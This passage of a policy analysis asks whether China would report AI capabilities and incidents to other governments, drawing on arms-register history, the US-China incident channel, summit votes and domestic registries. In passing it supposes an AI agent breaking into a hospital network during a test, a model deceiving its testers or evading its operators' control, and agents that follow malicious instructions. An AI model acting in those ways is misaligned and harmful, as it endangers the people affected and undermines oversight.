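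Existing rules on computing require companies to report to a regulator, rather than governments to report to one another. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The rule applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including Chinese companies. In 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Neither the Paris Call nor the published outline of the Manchester Compact contains a request for information on computing capacity.

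No major government has proposed a yearly count of military AI systems. The closest measure is the 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. China has not endorsed it. The arms register covers armed drones, but it doesn't record whether a pilot or a computer program selects the targets.

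### The incident channel with the United States

China came closest to accepting a reporting duty at a summit in Washington in September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that both governments' statements included the agreement. China's one-page statement gave few details. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, in a fact sheet quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). An earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had produced no joint statement.

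Unlike China's earlier commitments on AI, the channel would carry facts about particular events. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would show how each side looks for dangerous behavior, but not necessarily what it found in any model.

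In mid-November, the channel's threshold for an alert, its staffing and the response to a warning were still not public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The threshold matters most. Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese company breaks into a foreign hospital's network during a test, and engineers stop it within an hour. Chinese officials could reasonably call this a serious incident, because the company lost control of its system, or a minor one, because nobody was harmed.

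The two governments could misunderstand each other about what the channel covers. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Researchers usually reserve that term for AI far more capable than people. The agreement covers the hospital break-in if officials treat the term as a new name for AI, but it covers hardly any incidents if they use the researchers' meaning. The P5 spent years on their nuclear glossary to prevent this kind of confusion, and there is no AI glossary of similar standing.

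Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether the channel works. They can see when a yearly report is missing because it has a due date, but when no incidents are reported, only the two governments may ever know whether nothing happened or one of them withheld a report. China has also refused contact with Washington before. In February 2023, its defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

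The United States is also hesitant. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reported. At the Shenzhen summit in November, the two presidents agreed on another principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterward, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer agreement covers far more decisions but is looser, since a commander who approves a list of targets once a day is "involved" in every strike that follows.

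### What China has told the UN about military AI

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference in Geneva reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In the paper, China urged countries, above all the major powers, to develop military AI with restraint, not to seek absolute military advantage through it and to keep humans in control. China was early among the large military powers in publishing a paper devoted to the subject, but the paper included no proposal for regular data exchange and no account of what China's own forces were using.

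China's State Council Information Office restates these positions in the military AI section of its November 2025 white paper. It commits the country to keeping the relevant weapons under human control and says China will not join an AI arms race, while confirming that China is building AI into its forces. The Chinese text is slightly firmer than the official English version. Mokry translates it as requiring that AI systems remain under human control "at all times", a phrase the English version omits. The section names no system, program, budget or test.

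It also doesn't mention transparency, unlike the section on outer space in the same chapter. There the government says it registers its space objects, announces when spacecraft will re-enter the atmosphere and warns other countries of possible collisions. Chinese officials therefore know what useful notification in a new field looks like. They probably list no such measures for AI because no treaty requires China to register a targeting program and no sensor lets other countries track one. In space, a treaty obliges China to register what it launches, and foreign radars can track a satellite whether or not China reports it.

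Definitions could empty a future report of content. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed to treat such a weapon as unacceptable only if it had five traits together:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations.

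A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself but obeys a stop command lacks the third trait. If a reporting form used this definition, China could deploy thousands of these drones and truthfully file a nil report. Almost any other country could do the same, since few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off.

### Votes, summits and China's own proposals

China has joined some international statements on AI but not others. In the table below, REAIM refers to the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

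| Date | Occasion | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First REAIM summit, The Hague | Endorsed the call to action |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, Britain | Signed the declaration |
| December 2023 | General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul | Did not endorse the blueprint for action |
| December 2024 | General Assembly resolution on military AI | Voted in favor |
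| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Signed the statement |
| February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña, Spain | Did not endorse the declaration |
| September 2026 | Summit with the United States | Agreed to the incident channel |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Did not sign |

Neither the Seoul blueprint nor the Spanish declaration from the REAIM summits required regular reports, so a dislike of reporting does not explain China's refusals to endorse them. The United States also did not endorse the Spanish declaration, which only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed.

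The choice of forum is a better explanation. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the General Assembly resolution of December 2024, and China voted for it three months after declining to endorse the document from their summit in Seoul. This fits the 2025 white paper, which argues that the UN should have the central role in new fields of security and that rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace norms that all countries accept. The same objection could explain China's absence from the Paris Call. China's preference for the UN is strong but not absolute, since in 2023 it signed the Bletchley declaration, a non-UN document that supported greater transparency by companies developing the most advanced AI.

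China's own proposals focus on who makes the rules and who gets access to the technology. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's top diplomat was still promoting such a body in June 2026, as the G7 discussed which "trusted partners" should have access to American models. In July, China Daily reported that an agreement on a global AI organization had been signed (*Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026).

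Even if its founders have other aims, a permanent organization could help with reporting by receiving reports, sending reminders and chasing missing data. The OPCW does this for chemicals, but nobody does it for the P5. China also keeps asking for rules with wide membership. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* describes a Chinese appeal in September 2026 for a UN-led framework, on the grounds that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. The United States has opposed that approach. At the Security Council in September 2025, an American official rejected any attempt by international bodies to exercise centralized control over AI.

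Mokry is skeptical of the 2025 white paper as a whole, arguing that the Chinese government uses selective transparency and risk-reduction measures to appear responsible without accepting the same constraints as others. The incident channel is a partial exception, since both sides would be obliged to give each other the same warnings. How much it counts against her argument depends on whether China ever sends a warning.

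### What Chinese companies report at home

The Chinese government demands far more information from its AI companies than it has offered to other governments. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du 2022), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that companies must provide information about their training data and complete a security self-assessment. The public can read only a much shorter description.

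Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer chatbots and other generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and publishes their names. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies need to test a model using a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable.

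These test results would be of limited use to foreign governments because most of the 31 risks concern content, including subversion, discrimination and infringement of personal rights. A high score shows that a chatbot avoids topics forbidden in China, but it gives little information about whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or would evade its operators' control. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025 does discuss those dangers, but it is voluntary and does not produce filings.

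Chinese law also requires companies to report major cybersecurity incidents, such as data breaches and network failures. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other network operators have four. The rules would probably cover an AI agent that broke into another company's servers, but not a model that deceived its testers in a laboratory.

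Chinese law prohibits sending some of this information abroad without a government decision. Under 2021 rules on software flaws, a company must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also prohibit anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory whose model found a dangerous flaw in widely used software could therefore warn the maker, but not a foreign government directly.

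| Information | What Chinese authorities receive | What foreign governments receive |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and chatbots | Filings with self-assessments | Names and short public descriptions |
| Safety tests | Results for registered services | What companies choose to publish |
| Cybersecurity incidents | Reports within hours | No routine reports; a channel to Washington for AI incidents |
| Military AI | Internal reports, presumably | Position papers and a section of a white paper |

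The European Union and the United States show the same contrast. The European Commission does not routinely share the notices it receives under the AI Act with other governments, and the American reports of 2023 and 2024 went to the US Department of Commerce. Given the contrast, though, China could not plausibly offer the excuse that it lacks the means to collect information about AI.

Foreign governments can also test some Chinese AI models directly, a source of information that the arms trade lacks. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own servers and found that AI agents based on one of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents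 based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The center needed no Chinese report to check the models' capabilities and weaknesses. An importer's return, by contrast, can confirm that a tank exists but not how well it works. Open weights don't cover training data, models that companies keep private or anything built for the armed forces.

### How AI differs from arms

The arms register works, to the extent it does, because weapons such as frigates, unlike AI, are large, expensive, slow to build and sold under government license.

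Companies build most AI, often for customers worldwide, and a government may not know what they have trained. Chinese law gives the government more information about services open to the public than about models that a company uses only internally. Developers may run their most capable systems internally for months.

AI models are also hard to count. A company can copy a model in minutes, and thousands of users can modify their own versions. Two governments that agreed to report their "number of advanced models" could produce any figure they liked by choosing what counted as a separate model. Computing hardware is easier to count, and the amount a country has limits what it can train. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training uses 40 percent of that capacity. The center would need about 29 days to reach the European threshold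 of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With 1,000 chips, it would need more than nine months. An inspector who knew how many chips a site held could tell whether an undeclared training run of that size was possible there.

Sellers' records of chip sales could be compared with the buyer's declaration. Like the arms register, this comparison would miss purchases from domestic factories, and China is trying to make more of its own chips. It would also miss smuggled chips.

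Export controls discourage China from reporting on AI in a way that has no real parallel in its arms reporting. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute was still unresolved when the presidents met in November. A complete declaration could reveal restricted chips that had reached China anyway and would show American officials which controls were working. China also claims sovereignty over the computing infrastructure and data on its territory, so it might regard foreign inspection of a data center as a political question as well as a technical one.

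AI changes too quickly for yearly reports to work well. A government that delivers a tank in January 2025 has until the end of May 2026, almost 17 months later, to report it to the arms register, and the tank will still be in service. An AI model released in January 2025 would have several successors by then. China's register report for 2013 was still useful when it arrived eight weeks late, but a warning about an AI agent spreading through foreign networks would be worthless after that long, and perhaps within hours.

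Civilian uses make it hard to define which AI systems governments should have to report. The same model can translate a menu or search satellite images for targets, and its developer may not know which customers do what. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by requiring governments to declare civilian plants above certain sizes, whatever their purpose. A reporting threshold based on the computing used to train a model would apply the same approach to AI. But while a chemical plant stays above its threshold for decades, better training methods can let a later model match an earlier one with far less computing. Officials would therefore have to revise an AI threshold repeatedly.

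Reports on computing hardware could also raise the dispute over Taiwan's status, because Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If a report had a column for the exporting state or the state of origin, as the arms register does, an accurate entry would often name Taiwan. China left that register over American entries that named Taiwan. Drafters could avoid the dispute by asking for the type of chip and the location of the data center, which matter more for safety than where the chip was made. They could also follow the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" and has both Taiwan and China as members.

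### The published arguments over arms as a model for AI

*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, draws on Cold War measures that could reduce the risk of accidents with military AI. One of its proposals is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. The 1972 agreement did not require either navy to disclose how many ships it had, so it offers a model of arms transparency, other than the yearly return, that rivals can adopt while keeping their inventories secret.

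In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) makes the more ambitious argument that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI agreement need be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. His argument applies mainly to AI that needs thousands of specialized chips. The preparation would include ways for inspectors to confirm what the chips are doing without learning company or military secrets, much like the information barriers in the P5 glossary. It would also include building a partial system early, so that governments could extend it quickly if they later agreed to.

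Both works concern what governments could do if they wanted to cooperate. Neither shows that a government's arms reports are a good guide to how it will treat AI, and critics doubt even the technical parallel. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) questions the popular idea of copying the agency. IAEA inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, which are scarce, physical and hard to produce. Chips resemble those materials in some ways, but a trained model does not. Once someone has copied its weights, counting chips will not show where all the copies are.

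Disclosure may also do more harm with AI than with tanks. Knowing how many tanks a country has does not enable a neighbor to disable them, but a detailed AI incident report may describe the input that makes a system fail, which an adversary could try the next day. This concern resembles China's argument that a weaker nuclear power needs secrecy to survive. It is a good reason to keep some technical details confidential, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that an incident occurred, since a short warning can leave out those details.

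China's arms record is a better guide to its approach to military AI than to commercial AI. The Chinese government treats military AI as a subject for arms control, covering it in the same white paper as missiles and chemical weapons and stating its views through the same diplomatic channels. Commercial AI in China has different regulators with their own filing systems, and its companies want foreign customers and often publish their models. The chemical industry is a closer comparison for commercial AI than the arms trade is, because it has civilian plants and business reasons to cooperate. However, no inspector has yet asked to see a Chinese data center under an AI treaty.
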